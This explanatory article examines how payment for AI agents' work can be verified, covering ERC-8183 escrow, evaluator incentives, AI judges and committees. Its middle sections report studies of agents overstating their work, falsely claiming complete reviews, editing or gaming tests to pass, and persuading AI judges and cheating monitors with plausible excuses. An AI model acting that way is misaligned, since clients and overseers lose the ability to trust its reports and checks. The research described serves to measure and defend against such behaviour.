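# Who verifies that an AI agent did the job it was paid for

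## Why is it hard to tell whether an agent has finished a job?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can plan and carry out a task without a person directing each step. Agents write code, search databases and buy things, and some now hire other agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of the economy in which agents deal with one another faster, and in greater numbers, than people can directly oversee. In these markets one side pays the other to do work, but they mostly lack a good way to settle whether the work was done.

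Much of this economy is still small, and some of it is registered or planned but not working. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard that gives agents a public identity on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep and no single company can edit). It counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May 2026. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file and a live address where they could take requests. The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had yet deployed it on any of the three blockchains. ASPERN's *Counterparty check*, a commercial tracker that is useful only as a rough guide to scale, listed about 412,000 jobs between agents on Base in October 2026 and a total of about $1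 million settled between agents. If the two figures cover the same jobs, the average job was worth about $2.50.

### One job, from order to payment

Suppose a company will pay $1,000 to whoever cleans its sales database and writes a report on what the figures show. The company, or the agent that acts for it, is the client, and the agent that takes the job is the provider. They are strangers, so a client who pays first might not get the work, and a provider who works first might not get paid. The old remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until a stated condition is met.

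*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a bare version of this arrangement for agents. An ERC, or Ethereum Request for Comments, is a proposal for a technical standard on the Ethereum blockchain, and this one was still a draft in late November. It replaces the human escrow agent with a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and moves money by fixed rules.

The client first creates the job by writing a description, setting an expiry time and naming an evaluator, who will accept or reject the work. The job is now Open. The client can choose the provider later, perhaps after taking bids, and either side can propose the price. The client can cancel the job until it has paid money in.

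Once the client pays the 1,000 dollars into the contract, the job is Funded and the client can no longer withdraw the money on its own. This protects the provider, which has yet to do the work. When the provider submits the finished work, the job becomes Submitted. The database and the report are stored elsewhere, and only a short reference to them goes on the blockchain. This is typically a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes.

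From here, only the evaluator can rule on the work. If it accepts, the job is Completed and the contract pays the provider, less any platform fee. If it rejects, the job is Rejected and the client gets its money back. The evaluator can also reject a Funded job before any work arrives. If the expiry time passes with the money still in the contract, anyone may trigger a refund to the client, and the job ends as Expired. The provider therefore goes unpaid if the evaluator never answers. Rejection and expiry are final because the standard has no dispute process.

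Crapis and colleagues leave open how the evaluator decides. The contract identifies the evaluator only by an address, so the evaluator may be a hired expert, an AI model, another smart contract that checks a mathematical proof, or the client. They warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and suggest that valuable jobs rely on the evaluator's reputation or on money it stands to lose.

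In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on Ethereum Magicians, a forum for proposed Ethereum standards, some developers objected that the standard is plain escrow with an AI label. That seems right, because the rules work the same way if every party is human. A poster named clawplaza, who had run a similar system since December 2025, thought the evaluator was "where the real complexity lives", especially for research, analysis and creative work.

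Any evaluator can have a reason to judge the work unfairly. A client that evaluates its own order, and has already read the report, can reject good work and keep both the report and the 1,000 dollars. A provider that controls the evaluator can approve its own work every time. In later posts on *ERC-8183*, from May 2026, someone asked whether a single agent could fill all three roles, and a developer named Bakugo32 answered that an agent judging its own execution is attesting to itself, which is not evaluation. An independent third party seems better, but it can be bribed, and even its ordinary fee can bias it. The sample code that Crapis and colleagues published with the draft goes beyond their written rules and lets a platform pay the evaluator a share of the price, but only when the evaluator approves the job.

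### Running, following the procedure and getting it right

A provider that reports a finished job may have evidence for any of three claims, and people easily take one for another.

The weakest claim is that the agent ran, which timestamped logs support. A stronger claim is that the agent ran the agreed procedure on the right data, for instance a particular version of a record-matching program on the client's database. But the client is usually paying for a result that meets the acceptance condition, the agreed rule for what counts as a finished job.

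An agent can follow the agreed procedure without delivering what the client wanted. Suppose the procedure merges any two customer records with the same email address, and a married couple shares one. The database loses a customer, even though the provider can prove that the program ran exactly as agreed. A provider may also ignore the procedure, fix the records by a better method and deliver just what the client wanted. According to *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the systems that agents use to trade, proof of execution establishes conformity only if the statement it proves encodes the acceptance condition.

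Sometimes a client cares how the job is done, for example because customer data must never leave a certain server. The acceptance condition should then include the procedure. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends watching the process as well as the outcome for such tasks, and for long or critical ones, though this costs more.

TMerlini, another developer in the May posts, attaches a hash of the agent's output to every run. If the submitted file matches the hash, the two sides no longer have to argue about what the agent produced, but they may still disagree about whether it is any good.

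Proof that somebody authorised a payment doesn't show that the agent did the work. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates to record what an agent may spend, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent keeps an audit trail of what a user approved. Neither shows whether the user received what they paid for, according to CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* One builder on the Ethereum forum complained that "everyone verifies the payment, nobody verifies the work", though the builder had its own verification product to promote.

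### What a program can check

Sun and colleagues divide tasks into objective ones, where a program can check the acceptance condition, and subjective ones, where someone has to judge. Their standard example of an objective task is sorting. The output must be in order and contain exactly the elements of the input, and a few lines of code can check both conditions.

The 1,000-dollar order requires a cleaned database and a report with sound conclusions. A program can test whether the database is free of duplicates and its totals reconcile, but a person or an AI model has to judge whether the report's conclusions are sound.

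"Subjective" is a slightly misleading word for the second half. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish how far success at a task is a matter of preference from how hard and costly it is to verify. Whether a logo is compelling is largely a matter of preference. Whether a price rise caused sales to fall in the spring is a factual question, but answering it is expensive, and the database may not contain enough information to do so. Both tasks count as subjective here because both need a judge, but two honest judges can disagree about the logo without either being wrong, which isn't possible with the price rise.

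Tomašev and colleagues also advise a client to break a job down until each piece can be checked with an available method. The example job would become two contracts, one for the database and one for the report. This is sensible and would make the database contract easy to settle, but the report would be as hard to judge as before. The pieces also aren't really independent, since a well-argued report based on a badly cleaned database can still be wrong.

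### Paying for bad work, refusing good work

An evaluator can err by approving payment for work that does not meet the acceptance condition (false acceptance) or by refusing payment for work that does (false rejection). It is easy to avoid just one of these errors, since rejecting everything prevents false acceptances and approving everything prevents false rejections.

Some figures for the example job show why both matter. Honest effort costs the provider 600 dollars, so an honest provider earns 400 if it is paid its 1,000. A competent check costs 50. Suppose that worthless work costs nothing to produce and that the provider will never need this client again. The table gives the provider's average earnings under five imaginary evaluators. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad work the evaluator approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of good work it refuses.

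| Evaluator | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Honest provider earns | Provider of worthless work earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 400 | 1,000 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | −600 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | −100 | 500 |
| Strict | 5% | 30% | 100 | 50 |
| Lenient | 30% | 5% | 350 | 300 |

Honest work earns 50 dollars more than cheating under both the strict and the lenient evaluator because their two error rates add up to the same total. If *a* is the false acceptance rate and *r* is the false rejection rate, an honest provider earns 1,000 × (1 − *r*) − 600 on average, and a cheat earns 1,000 × *a*. Honest work therefore earns more only if *a* + *r* is below 0.4. More generally, the sum of the two rates must stay below the provider's profit margin, the share of the price left after paying for honest work. If honest work cost 900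 dollars instead of 600, an evaluator that wrongly rejected one good job in ten would remove the financial reason to be honest, even if it never accepted a bad one. Bonds and reputation can change this calculation by penalizing cheating.

The calculation leaves out the 50 dollars that the check costs, which someone has to pay whether the work is good or bad. An evaluator can also save effort by taking the fee and approving the work without looking at it, and that approval looks the same on the blockchain as a careful one.

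Sun and colleagues call the corresponding guarantees soundness and completeness. Soundness limits how often, or how cheaply, nonconforming work gets through. Completeness requires that an honest provider have a way to win acceptance within the job's time and budget, which is a little broader than a low false rejection rate. For example, a perfectly accurate check that costs 2,000 dollars is useless for a 1,000-dollar job. Sun and colleagues assessed 12 existing systems and standards and found none with full support for either guarantee. For soundness, seven had partial support and five had none. For completeness, four had partial support and four had none. The question did not apply to the other four, such as pure payment protocols, because they offer no acceptance service. ERC-8183 had no support for completeness because a provider whose evaluator refuses to act has no other way to get paid.

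### Courts, platforms and card refunds

People already have institutions for handling disputes over unfinished work, and software making the deal is not much of an obstacle in principle. In July 2024, the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting that extends to deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). Under the model law, a contract does not lose its force merely because no human reviewed it. By default, what an automated system does counts as the act of the person who uses it, even if the outcome was unexpected. The model law is binding only in countries that enact it.

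Taking a dispute over an agent's work to court is often impractical. Small claims in England and Wales took 41 weeks to reach trial in April to June 2026, according to the Law Gazette, while the sample code for ERC-8183 accepts jobs that expire in little more than five minutes. A client with a $1,000 grievance would also have to find out who is behind a blockchain address, which country they are in, and what terms the two agents dealt under, which often can't be established. The American Arbitration Association and the blockchain company Integra Ledger, which launched a protocol for attaching legal terms to agents' transactions, say such deals typically lack verifiable terms, a defined jurisdiction and a clear path to recourse, according to The Paypers.

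A platform can settle disputes faster by holding the money and having its staff rule on complaints, but both parties must have joined it and must trust it. Agents from different organisations may share no such platform. The staff must also still judge whether the report is sound. Chargebacks, where a bank reverses a card payment at the buyer's request, protect only the buyer, and a transfer of digital currency on a blockchain has no card issuer to reverse it.

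Card disputes, legal action and arbitration each still work in some settings. Agents increasingly shop for people with ordinary cards, and those purchases can be disputed much as before. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, notes that Visa announced live agent transactions in July 2026. Legal action can be worthwhile for a large contract between identifiable firms. Arbitration may also get cheaper. In *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator, at first only for construction cases decided on documents alone. In the association's podcast episode *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, its president, Bridget McCormack, argues that click-through terms and the rest of e-commerce's legal framework may not carry over to agents at all.

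### Who could do the judging

For the small, fast jobs that remain, engineers and researchers have proposed several kinds of verifier:

- A test suite runs checks that the client wrote in advance, or an AI judge reads the work against written criteria.
- A client can rely on the provider's track record, meaning the approvals and ratings that earlier clients left.
- With a proof of execution, cryptography or secure hardware shows that a particular program ran on a particular input.
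- Jurors vote on the work and earn money for matching the majority, in the hope that each expects the others to tell the truth.
- Under a challenge period, the work stands as accepted unless someone disputes it within a fixed time.
- In an escalating bond game, anyone who wants to overturn the current answer must put more money behind a different one.
- Scalable oversight, which comes from AI safety research, covers methods such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides, so that a weaker judge can supervise work it could not check unaided.

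## Can tests or an AI judge tell whether the work was done?

The easiest way to verify a job is to take the provider's word for it. An agent that delivers a cleaned database usually also describes what it did, and a client in a hurry may read only the description. In 2026, several research groups compared such descriptions with logs of the agents' actions.

### What agents report about their own work

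In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports of their work with the logged commands and results that came before them. They took the reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents, and sampled at most one per session. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a claim that the log contradicted or did not fully support. Some of the unsupported claims may still have been true.

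They also sorted 339 claims that agents took back after users challenged them. In 69 percent of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent, asked to repair a database with missing tables, added code to create them and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every block of instructions began with a comment and the new code skipped any block that did.

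In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of 12 models. They gave the models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each to describe the scope of its review. The files were small enough for every model to read them all. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 52.8 percent of these runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 opened every file more often than any other model, in 47 of its 100 runs, but in 39 of the other 53 it falsely claimed to have done so. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times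 as often as agents that had opened every file.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found a much lower rate, with severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real sessions, some of them from SWE-chat. The two figures are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim, while Transluce's 2 percent covers only severe cases. Most overstatements would probably cost the client of a 1,000-dollar job very little, but the client can't tell from the agent's report alone whether it contains a costly one.

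AI developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and known faults. R&D World quotes OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 on "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and the company acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents working under it without verifying them. When a provider subcontracts, the client may therefore be reading the provider's summary of a subcontractor's summary.

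### Passing the test without doing the task

A client can test the work instead of relying on the agent's report. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that an evaluation's scoring has to capture what the evaluator wants and resist gaming by the model. A test suite for paid work needs both properties, and it can have one without the other.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming by changing the tests for existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions implied that a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test might require 3. They told the agents that the instructions took priority and that they should stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had cheated.

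GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models, passed by cheating 76 percent of the time on 349 realistic software tasks when the researchers had altered one expected value in the tests. The rate was 54 percent when they had instead added a test that contradicted another, and only 2.9 percent on 103 simpler, single-file problems with one altered value. Some agents edited the tests, although their instructions forbade it. Others built an object that counted as equal to anything a test compared it with, or made a function track its calls and give a different answer the second time.

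Some of the remedies worked well, at least on these models:

- Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent on simple problems with contradictory tests, but on the realistic ones only from 66 to 54 percent.
- Letting the agent stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate on those realistic tasks from 54 to 9 percent. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
- Making the tests read-only prevented editing but left the subtler tricks available.
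- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero. It also lowered the agents' scores on the original, honest tasks.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in every run of one task. Gaming was also more than 43 times as common on a set of tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function as on one where it couldn't. METR noted, however, that the first set was also harder and used different software around the model.

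Newer models still do this. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. An evaluator that relied only on the tests would have counted the cheating as success.

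In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but clear signs that their methods are getting more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked outside computer systems, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been assigned. Rogero also cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, in which an AI auditor judged that 63 percent of one model's successful solutions on a public benchmark came from finding a known answer. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the client is paying for, because looking up answers ruins a benchmark, but a client who only wants working code may not mind.

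### Tests that check the wrong thing

A program makes a very good evaluator when it can check the whole acceptance condition. Sun and colleagues used the ERC-8183 escrow contract for jobs that required the provider to compute a document's hash. When they scripted the evaluator to sometimes rule wrongly or stay silent, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong answers and only 8 of the 16 right ones. When a program recomputed the hash and the provider could call that program itself, the escrow paid for all of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

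For most paid work, tests cover only part of the acceptance condition. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured this gap for software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests to grade the solutions. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written solutions without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected code was only untidy or broke the project's conventions, but some didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

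The agents had only one attempt each and could not respond to comments as a human developer would, and the newest model dated from 2025. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The gap still matters to an evaluator, because maintainers would have sent back work that passed the tests.

To adjust for inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 percent of them. If the original decisions were right, these human experts wrongly rejected 32 percent. Under such a judge, a provider who spends 600 dollars doing the example job honestly would make an average profit of 80 dollars instead of 400. The maintainers were working without their usual automated checks, so everyday reviews are probably more consistent, but expert human judgment is clearly not an error-free standard for evaluating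 tests or AI judges.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, in which AI agents and human engineers examined the tasks that an automated filter had flagged. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. The human engineers identified insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1 percent. A client writing tests for a 1,000-dollar order will probably do worse than the specialists who built this benchmark.

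An honest provider can lose its fee over even a trivial requirement. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues had eight models compute document hashes. All 64 attempts got the right result, but nine of the final answers failed a strict format check, eight of them from the same small model. A more tolerant program extracted the correct hash from the surrounding text in all nine.

For the sales database, the client might test that no two records share an email address. A provider can pass by deleting one record from every matching pair without checking which was correct, or whether both were. A second test, that total sales match the old total, would catch a deleted sale but not a deleted phone number. The client can keep adding tests, but they only cover failures that somebody thought of.

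Hiding the tests would make it harder to tailor work to them. But OpenAI found unstated requirements in hidden tests, and a client who wants to avoid paying could write a hidden test that nobody can pass. One compromise is to state every requirement in plain words, keep the test data secret and publish a hash of the tests before work starts. Afterwards, the provider could confirm that the client hadn't changed the tests. The provider could also object to any test that went beyond the stated requirements, though somebody would still have to rule on the objection.

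### Fourteen judges and 120 answers

Tests can't verify the report. An AI model is the obvious evaluator because it can compare the text with written criteria and return a verdict in seconds. Sun and colleagues tested how well such judges perform and how that affects payment.

The study used 120 requests from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers to everyday requests for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It included 24 answers at each score and counted a 3 or 4 as good enough to approve, so by the human ratings 48 answers qualified and 72 did not. Fourteen models, eight running locally and six through a commercial service, then scored the same answers on the same scale without seeing the human ratings.

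The table shows four of the judges. The first three are Qwen3.5 models, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters (its adjustable values). Qwen3.6 Plus is a related model that ran through the commercial service. The last column is the sum of the two error rates.

| Judge | Below-reference answers approved | Good answers not approved | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
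| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 of 72 (79.2%) | 4 of 48 (8.3%) | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 (38.9%) | 17 of 48 (35.4%) | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 of 72 (26.4%) | 19 of 48 (39.6%) | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 of 72 (22.2%) | 25 of 48 (52.1%) | 74.3% |

The larger Qwen3.5 models were much stricter and rejected some good answers as a result. The sum of the error rates still fell with size, so the 9B model is a better judge than the 2B model. Qwen3.6 Plus was even stricter, but by this measure it was no better than the 4B model.

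None of the four would make cheating unprofitable in the example job, where that requires the two rates to add up to less than 40 percent. With the 9B model as evaluator, an honest provider would earn about 4 dollars on average, and a provider of bad work would earn about 264 dollars. The 264 dollars is probably too high for a provider that submits something worthless, because many of the 72 answers were near misses and a judge should catch an empty report more often than a mediocre one.

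Some judges often returned no usable verdict. GLM-5.3 failed to give one for 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it reached its output limit while still reasoning. The local models gave a usable score in 825 of 960 cases under a strict reading of their output and in 890 under a more tolerant one. These failures reflect the settings more than the models' judgment, but a job with no verdict still expires unpaid.

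Sun and colleagues ran the verdicts through the escrow, settling all 120 answers under each of the 14 judges and two committees, for 1,920 settlements in total. They then repeated the settlements using the tolerant reading of the same model outputs. This change in parsing alone turned 91 expiry refunds into 67 payments and 24 outright rejections. Of the 67 new payments, 27 were for good answers and 40 were for answers below the reference.

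The human ratings allow a fair comparison of the judges, since all of them saw the same answers. They are a weaker guide to how often an AI evaluator would be wrong about a real contract, because helpfulness is not an acceptance condition that two parties agreed on, and human raters might disagree over whether an answer is a 2 or a 3. The error rates also depend on the mix of answers. Sun and colleagues chose equal numbers at every score, and a market in which most work is either excellent or very poor would be easier to judge. The example job would be harder than rating a reply to a request, because the judges would have to work out whether a sales report follows from a database. An evaluator there could, however, be given tools to recompute the figures.

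### Judges that believe what they read

The provider writes much of the text that an AI judge reads. Sun and colleagues call a judge's report persuasion-sensitive if the other side's wording can change it while the relevant facts stay the same. If training rewarded a model whenever a judge was satisfied, the model may have learned whatever wording satisfies judges, even if the provider didn't plan it.

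Yang and colleagues describe two cases of this kind. One model, trained to predict what a computer would output, began adding assurances of success to its predictions, and an AI judge gave it higher scores although its predictions were no more accurate. An assistant began ending its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. Boasting alone doesn't fool every judge, though. In a test that Yang and colleagues cite, fixed, persuasive replies that contained nothing about the task won less than 1 percent of the time against a 2023 version of GPT-4, while more carefully structured attacks did far better.

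The clearest error rates come from Zhong and colleagues, who asked two Claude models from 2025 to flag cheating in thousands of transcripts where the agent was known to have cheated. The models missed 11 to 14 percent of the cheating on simple problems and 35 to 58 percent on realistic ones, where there was far more code to read.

In one of the cases the judge missed, the task was to stop a program from using an outdated setting, but the altered test would pass only if that setting took priority. The agent satisfied the test and explained that it was preserving "backward compatibility", which is a legitimate reason for a programmer to keep old behaviour. The judge accepted the explanation, even though the change was the opposite of what the task required. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task, but either way the client would have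 paid for the wrong change.

Judges do much better when they have evidence to check the claims against. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model. The detector breaks a work report into separate claims and looks for support for each one in the agent's log. On 419 real reports it reached a macro-F1 score of 93 percent. (This score averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, so a detector can't do well by calling everything faithful.) Given the same logs but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model scored about 80 percent, so a good part of the improvement came from telling the judge what to look for.

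This is encouraging, but the detector only checks whether the agent described its work truthfully, and a truthful report can describe bad work. The detector also needs a full log, which the provider keeps in the example job. A provider willing to invent results could also invent the log, unless the work runs on a system that the client or a third party controls. Debate, in which a second model argues against the provider's account, is another way to give the judge more information.

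### When more judges help

If one judge is unreliable, the client might hire several and go with the majority. The case for doing so goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who worked out in 1785 how the accuracy of a majority depends on the accuracy of its members. Suppose there are *n* judges, an odd number, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

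C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Here *k* is the number of judges who get it right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*.

With three judges who are each right 80 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.896, or 0.967 with seven judges.

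By the same formula, adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is usually wrong. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of seven only 29 percent. A judge can be accurate overall and still fail to catch bad work. If 80 percent of submissions are good, a judge that approves everything is right 80 percent of the time, but a committee of seven such judges will approve all the bad work. To reduce false acceptance, a committee needs members who usually reject bad work. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, five of the eight local models approved more than half of the 72 below-reference answers.

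Independence is the other condition, and AI judges may not meet it. They can share an underlying model, a prompt, a search tool or a source of information, and they all read the same report. Let *r* now stand for the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistake tells you nothing about whether another made the same mistake, and 1 if they always go wrong together. When every pair of judges has the same correlation, *n* judges are worth only

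*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones, in the sense that the share of wrong votes varies as much as it would among that many independent judges. Seven judges at *r* = 0.5 are worth 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75.

| Correlation between errors | Three judges are worth | Seven judges are worth | Any number of judges is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 10 |
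| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

The correction can't go back into Condorcet's formula, because two groups of judges with the same correlation can go wrong in different patterns. Sun and colleagues use one simple pattern to show how much correlation can raise the error rate. All the judges take their verdict from a common source, such as the same misleading paragraph, with probability *r*, and otherwise they judge independently. Suppose each judge is wrong 20 percent of the time and *r* is 0.5. A committee of seven errs 20 percent of the time when its judges share a source, the same as a single judge, and 3.3 percent of the time when they judge independently. Each case happens half the time, so the overall error rate is just under 12 percent. Adding judges reduces the error only in the independent case, so the overall rate never falls below 10 percent, which is *r* multiplied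 by the error rate of one judge.

If a competent check costs 50 dollars, seven judges would cost 350 dollars on a 1,000-dollar job. Since the seven are equivalent to fewer than two judges, the money would be better spent on one judge with more time and better tools.

Sun and colleagues did not calculate *r* for their own judges, but some of their results look like shared error. They paired Qwen3.5 9B with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, and required both to approve. Qwen alone had wrongly approved 19 answers, and the pair wrongly approved 17. Gemma returned no usable verdict on the other two, so it never rejected an answer that Qwen had wrongly approved. This could mean that the same features of an answer mislead both models, or just that Gemma approves most answers. Telling these apart would require comparing the pair with hypothetical judges that have the same approval rates but err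 independently.

Asking one model repeatedly can help even less. When Sun and colleagues had the local models judge the same 12 answers a second time, with randomness switched off, all 96 repeats matched the first result, so seven copies of such a judge would add nothing to one. The hosted models varied more. The least consistent matched its first verdict on only 7 of the 12 answers, which makes its errors a little more independent but any single verdict harder to trust.

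They also tried majority voting in every possible committee of three, five and seven of the eight local models. Under the tolerant reading of the scores, single judges wrongly approved between 19 and 67 of the 72 below-reference answers, while committees of seven approved between 42 and 50. The typical figure was 44 or 45 for every committee size, so larger committees made the result more predictable but no better. A client worried only about paying for bad work would have done better with the strictest single judge than with any committee of seven, but it would first have had to identify that judge by testing all eight on work of known quality.

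The voting rule mattered more than the number of judges. When Sun and colleagues added a third model, Ministral 3 3B, to the pair and still required unanimous approval, wrongful approvals fell from 17 to 13, but the committee also withheld approval from more good answers and failed to reach a decision more often. When they let a majority of the three decide instead, wrongful approvals doubled from the pair's 17 to 34, while the committee withheld approval from fewer good answers and left fewer cases undecided than the pair had. Because unanimity favours the client and majority voting favours the provider, the two would need to agree on a rule, along with the price, before the work starts.

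## What do an approval, a track record or a proof of execution establish?

The ERC-8183 escrow contract takes its verdict from a single address, no matter how many judges read the work, and whoever controls that address decides whether the provider gets paid. AI judges often make mistakes, but even an evaluator with perfect judgment can give the wrong verdict, or none. A client or provider who doesn't want to depend on the evaluator's honesty can use the provider's track record, or proof of what the provider's software did.

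### One evaluator with sole control

ERC-8183 refunds the client if the evaluator never answers, so an evaluator can threaten to stay silent unless the provider hands over part of its payment, even when the work deserves approval. Staying silent costs the evaluator at most a fee, and a provider that has already spent 600 dollars on the work is better off giving up half of its payment than getting nothing.

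Bribery is the more obvious problem. A provider that submits worthless work has no costs, so if the job pays 1,000 dollars, it can pay any bribe below that and still profit. Sun and colleagues reason that bribing an evaluator with no bond to approve bad work takes no more than the value of the evaluator's future business. If the evaluator expects to make 20 dollars on each of ten more jobs, a 300-dollar bribe leaves it better off even if it is exposed and loses the 200 dollars. A newly created evaluator may have almost nothing to lose. Requiring a bond raises the bribe needed. A client can also bribe the evaluator to reject good work.

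*Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to control the evaluator without bribing anyone. One person can run both the provider and the evaluator under different addresses. If clients pick evaluators from an open pool, an attacker can fill the pool with its own identities (a Sybil attack). If a marketplace assigns evaluators through a public blockchain transaction, an attacker that sees the pending transaction can get its own processed first and substitute an evaluator it controls. Plain ERC-8183 is less exposed to substitution because the client names the evaluator when it creates the job.

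Mao and colleagues suggest choosing a committee of evaluators at random, making them post bonds, and watching for unusual approval patterns. They class collusion against escrow among the more speculative attacks in their survey because few of their sources document it directly. The incentives to collude are clear enough, but there isn't yet good evidence of how often it happens.

### Letting the provider call the check

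The document-hashing experiment described earlier compared a scripted evaluator with a program the provider could call. Sun and colleagues also tested an intermediate arrangement in which only the evaluator could run the program. They used the same 28 scenarios each time, seven for each of four documents. The scripted evaluator approved all 12 wrong submissions and rejected or ignored half of the 16 right ones.

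| Who can accept the work | Wrong work paid | Right work paid |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, at its own discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that recomputes the hash, but only the evaluator can run it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the provider can also run | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

Sun and colleagues wrote the scenarios to cause failures, so the results show what the contract allows and what a change to it prevents, not how often failures happen in a real market. With an honest, responsive evaluator, the first arrangement would have paid for all the correct work and none of the incorrect work.

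The middle row is probably the most useful. An accurate check stopped every wrongful payment but didn't help the unpaid providers, because the evaluator could decline to run it. Letting the provider run the check fixed that, but recomputing the hash on the blockchain used 3 to 21 times as much gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation) as an ordinary approval. The provider must also submit its request before the job expires.

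More importantly, the fix needs a program that can check the whole acceptance condition. In the example job, a program could check the database but not the report, so the provider still depends on the evaluator for the report.

### What the record of an approval leaves out

An approval on a blockchain is permanent and public, but Sun and colleagues argue against treating it as evidence that the work was good. A provider could deliver a sound report in one case and a worthless one in another, and the evaluator could approve both. The two blockchain records can be identical because ERC-8183 allows a reference to the work that isn't computed from its contents. More formally, let *T* be the record of a job and let *Y* be 1 if the work met the acceptance condition and 0 if it didn't. If the rules allow two histories with the same *T* but a different *Y*, nobody can work out *Y* from *T*.

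Using a hash as the reference ties the approval to one particular file, which someone can later read. But the record establishes that the file meets the stated condition only if it also contains a proof of that. Without such proofs, a provider's 50 approvals show only that evaluators approved its work 50 times.

### Track records anyone can write

ERC-8004, the identity standard for agents, is the main attempt to let agents carry such histories from one market to another. It has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file that describes the agent and where to reach it. The token is transferable, so a buyer can acquire an agent together with its ratings. In the reputation registry, clients rate agents with a number and up to two labels, and can link to a file with evidence. The validation registry is for independent checks of finished work,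 but nobody had yet deployed it.

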